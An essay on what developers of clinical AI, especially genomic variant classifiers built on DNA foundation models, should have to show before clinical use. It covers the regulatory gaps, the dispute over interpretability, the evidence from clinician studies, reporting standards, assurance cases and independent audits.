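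CLIA provides a partial safeguard by requiring a research laboratory to have a certificate if it reports results on individual patients for diagnosis or treatment. If researchers without a certificate use AlphaGenome to find a likely cause of a child's illness, a certified laboratory should therefore confirm the variant before it goes into the child's record. That laboratory will check that the variant is present, but CLIA does not require it to check AlphaGenome's prediction of what the variant does.

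European hospitals can make diagnostic products for their own use under lighter IVDR conditions, which do not require a notified body's certificate. A ranking program that a hospital built for itself on a research model might therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, because classification under Article 6(1) depends on third-party assessment. Parliament's health committee seems to have noticed the problem. Calea Europeană reports that the committee wants medical institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, and supports more flexibility for devices they develop themselves.

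## What a developer should have to show before clinical use

US, EU and British law mostly lets a company sell a medical model without showing how it computes a patient's result. Researchers disagree about whether that should change. Some want models for high-stakes decisions to be simple enough for a person to follow, while others would judge a model only by thorough tests of its results. Still others think developers should inspect a model's internals to find faults before they harm patients.

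### The dispute over explanation

#### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for models that are interpretable from the start. Its main objection to explaining a complex model afterwards is that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong about the model for the other 10%, and the doctor can't tell which patients those are.

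Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 entries per person. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts equally well and has fewer entries to get wrong. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain an error. Thomas Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) also favours interpretability by design.

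Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to data whose individual values are meaningful, such as age, and less to DNA sequences or images, where a single letter or pixel means little. The evidence from biology is mixed. Simple baselines matched or beat single-cell foundation models at predicting the effects of gene knockdowns, but the leading predictors of missense variants are too complex for a person to follow.

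Readable models can also learn confounders, as the 11-measurement regression for Alzheimer's disease may have done. Rudin's argument does support a more modest requirement that a developer report how well the best readable model does on the same test, so that a hospital can see what the complex model adds.

#### Testing results instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue for testing in a 2021 essay, which forms part of the thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022). They say explanations of single decisions are unreliable. A heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight part of the lung, but a doctor can't tell whether the model responded to an opacity there, to the edge of the heart or to a texture left by the X-ray machine. People tend to assume the model used the feature they would have used themselves. Even untrained networks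 can produce convincing heat maps.

They would instead require tests in many different populations and, as with drugs, treat randomised trials as the best evidence. Doctors have used paracetamol for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, because trials show that it is safe and effective. A plausible mechanism can even mislead. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because the accepted theory of how the cancer spread supported doing so. Trials later found that less drastic surgery gave similar survival.

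The comparison with drugs has limits. A tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, but a pathology model's input changes with the scanner. Developers can also retrain a model far more often than anyone can run a trial. Oakden-Rayner accepts that trials can't cover every medical AI system and looks for better tests before release. Those tests depend on suitable data. A model that relies on a confounder will pass if every test hospital shares that confounder. Most disease genes also have too few labelled variants for a meaningful test.

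#### Do explanations help clinicians notice errors?

Experiments with clinicians give mixed evidence on whether post-hoc explanations are useful. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's computation, just as a doctor's stated reasons can. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI highlighted the relevant region than when it gave only a prediction. The highlighting also made them more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

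*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour and colleagues, tested how biased AI affects clinicians' diagnoses. Clinicians in 13 US states judged nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them received explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. A standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased model. The explanations showed that this model was responding to irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

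Good studies of this kind are scarce. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The increase with the heat map was not statistically significant and amounts to about 7 of 875 readings. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice, so it could not test whether explanations help people reject wrong advice.

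These results are too weak to justify requiring patient-level explanations for clinical use. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A geneticist reviews the variant software's scores, so the software does not act autonomously.

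A company that chooses to show explanations should still have to test them. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable. In an insulin-dosing study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers gave doctors faulty explanations in 10 cases without telling them, by shuffling how much each factor had supposedly contributed to the dose. A company could use the same control for explanations of variants. If geneticists trust a score just as much when its explanation is nonsense, the explanation is making them more confident without helping them judge the score.

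#### Inspection by developers and auditors

Goodfire, announcing its collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, said that looking inside a model can also help find spurious correlations and reduce bias. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept this use. They think explanations are more useful to developers, auditors and regulators, who can examine many of them at once, than to a doctor with one patient. For example, heat maps showed that a skin cancer model was focusing on marks surgeons had drawn on the skin. Inspecting biological models has shown that Nucleotide Transformer's training data contained viral DNA and that the Alzheimer's classifier relied on fragment length.

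Sceptics reply that inspecting a model may produce only a plausible story. *Is model interpretability a code smell?*, a blog post about biological foundation models, suggests that people may want interpretability because they are using a model for something it doesn't suit. Drug companies already screen compounds by their effects on cells without knowing which protein each compound binds, and have adapted their research process to this.

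Inspecting a model can also miss a fault in the task it was given. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam describe a system whose racial bias came from how its developers had formulated the problem. Comparing the system's inputs, outputs and outcomes revealed the bias, which complete knowledge of the algorithm did not. A model should therefore not pass just because inspection finds no fault inside it.

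### What existing standards ask

Four published standards cover different stages in testing medical AI.

| Standard | Applies to | Data | Subgroups | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies that develop or test prediction models | Sources, eligibility, preparation and missing values | Performance in key subgroups, and steps towards fairness | Details of the full model, but not reasons for single predictions |
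| STARD-AI (2025) | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | Origin, labelling and division of the datasets | Possible bias and unfairness | A description of the AI test and its evaluation |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small studies in live clinical use | How staff collect inputs and handle missing or poor ones | Characteristics of patients and users, and steps towards fairness | How users see the output, and how often they agree with it |
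| FUTURE-AI (2025) | A system's whole life, from design to monitoring | Documented data that represent the intended settings | Identifying and testing for bias | Deciding with users what explanations they need, then testing them |

TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and DECIDE-AI are reporting checklists that set no minimum performance, so a study can satisfy them by accurately describing a poor model. FUTURE-AI recommends good practice but also leaves developers to set their own pass thresholds.

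None of the four has separate requirements for the pretrained model a product is built on. A developer could describe its own dataset fully without finding out whether the test cases were in the pretraining data, whether the embeddings encode the hospital or the gene, or which other products use the same embeddings. A company that built a test on Nucleotide Transformer could complete a checklist without learning about the viral DNA.

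### How an assurance case works

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It can cover the pretrained model because it starts from the risks of a particular product instead of from a fixed checklist. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases of this kind, and the NHS in England asks makers of health software to provide one.

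The developer begins with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "no test variant was used in training". The developer then gives evidence, such as a comparison of the training and test files that finds no matches, and explains why it supports the claim. In this example, the comparison would have found any variant that was in both files.

The developer then looks for defeaters, which are doubts that could undo the case. A variant might appear under a different name in each file, so even an accurate comparison would miss it. Someone might have used an old version of the training file for the comparison, which would make the evidence worthless. A reviewer might find a duplicate, which would disprove the claim. The developer has to answer each doubt or record it as a limit on the product's use.

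An assurance case can become paperwork that doesn't test whether a system is safe. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those who prepared its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A developer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which results would stop the release, and by paying someone else to look for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong.

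### A worked case for a variant classifier

Suppose a company uses a probe on a frozen DNA model to score variants in 60 genes linked to inherited heart disease. It has enough labelled variants to calibrate 40 of the genes separately, and it calibrates the other 20 as a group. Its main claim is that the evidence from a score is at least as strong as the software reports. The limits in the table are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own.

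| Part of the case | Evidence | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A statement limiting use to rare missense variants in the 60 genes, with review by a geneticist and other evidence | The software scores a variant outside that scope |
| Data provenance | The source and date of every label, and the exact version of the DNA model | The company can't identify the version, or can't tell which labels relied on earlier predictors |
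| Leakage | Separate genes for training and testing the probe, and a search of the pretraining data for test variants | Related genes are on both sides, or accuracy falls when the company removes variants found in pretraining |
| Calibration by gene | A likelihood ratio with a 95% interval for each gene or group | The lower limit is too low for the strength reported |
| Calibration by ancestry | The share of harmless variants wrongly given evidence of pathogenicity, compared at similar population frequencies | The upper 95% limit exceeds 5% in any ancestry group |
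| Internal reliance | Ablation of information that identifies the gene | The 20 grouped genes no longer reach the strength reported |
| Silent trial | Results from current patients, hidden from the staff treating them | The upper 95% limit for harmful errors exceeds 1 in 500 patients |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | A rehearsal of a recall | A laboratory can't identify the affected patients within five days |

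#### Calibration

Suppose one gene has 50 labelled pathogenic variants and 50 benign ones, and 30 of the pathogenic and 3 of the benign variants score high. The likelihood ratio is (30/50)/(3/50) = 10, well above the 5.79 that ClinGen's calibration requires for moderate evidence. But the estimate depends on only three benign variants. The standard error of its natural logarithm is

√(1/30 − 1/50 + 1/3 − 1/50) ≈ 0.57

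which gives a 95% interval from 3.3 to 31. The software may therefore report only supporting evidence for this gene, which requires a ratio of 2.41.

Tests within each ancestry group also need enough data. If the software wrongly gives evidence of pathogenicity to 3% of harmless variants in one group, the company needs about 280 harmless variants from that group to show that the true share is below 5%. These rules will delay some products and prevent others from giving scores for poorly studied genes. That will harm some patients, but a score of unknown reliability could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

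#### Reliance on the gene's identity

In the 20 grouped genes, a high likelihood ratio might reflect only which gene a variant is in. Comparing variants within each gene would show this, but some genes have no labelled benign variants, so the company also needs to test the model's internals.

The company can use the same kind of ablation as the one proposed for EVEE's splice-site explanations, but remove the information that identifies the gene. If the group's likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2, while removing random directions leaves it near 8, the score depended heavily on that information. The ablation may also have removed real information about the protein's function, but the company should have to show that it did before release. The company should repeat the test for conservation, which a laboratory may already have counted as evidence under another code.

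#### Silent trial and withdrawal

A silent trial tests the software on the files and patients it will be used for in practice. An independent panel classifies each patient's variants with and without the score, then uses later evidence, such as family studies, to judge which classification was right. A harmful error is a wrong classification that the score caused.

If the panel finds no harmful errors in 1,500 patients, the upper 95% limit on the harmful error rate is about 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. One error would raise it to about 1 in 316, and the company would need about 2,370 patients in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1 in 500. A silent trial can't show how geneticists react to the score, so the company should then run a small supervised study in live use, of the kind DECIDE-AI covers.

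After release, the company should suspend the software if the scores of its reference variants change without explanation. It should stop reporting evidence for a gene if new expert classifications contradict that gene's calibration. If the DNA model's developer discovers contamination, the company should suspend the software until it has repeated any affected tests. Every patient's report should record the software version and score so that laboratories can find and recheck earlier cases.

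### Who should audit, and with what access

The developer should audit its product first, because it knows the system best and can correct faults early. But it loses money if an audit delays the release, so it has a reason to choose an easy test set or interpret the results favourably. Goodfire acknowledged that fragment length in the Alzheimer's test might reflect a confounder, yet it presented the finding as a new class of biomarkers. A hospital partner may not be independent either. The Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology behind its collaboration with Goodfire, according to Goodfire's announcement.

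An auditor with no stake in the product should therefore repeat every test that could block release. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. A regulator or a group of hospitals could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fund that all companies pay into. The auditor should publish the test plan in advance and report every result, including failures. Hospitals should also take part, because they know their own patients and equipment. *The medical algorithmic audit*, another paper in Oakden-Rayner's thesis, proposes that developers and users share responsibility for auditing.

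An auditor who has access only to the software's outputs can test calibration and compare results between ancestry groups and between versions. Probes and ablations require the weights, or a service that lets the auditor read and change activations. A leakage search requires the training data.

Companies may refuse to hand over weights for commercial reasons, and training data may include confidential patient records. In either case, the auditor could work on the company's computers and take away only the results. If the company insists on running the leakage search itself, the auditor could supply a list of sequences that secretly includes some known to be in the training data and some that are invented. A search that misses the known sequences or reports finding the invented ones is unreliable.

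A company that builds on another developer's closed model may not be able to give auditors this access. It should secure access for them in its contract with the developer before building the product, or choose a model with public weights and training data, such as Evo 2.
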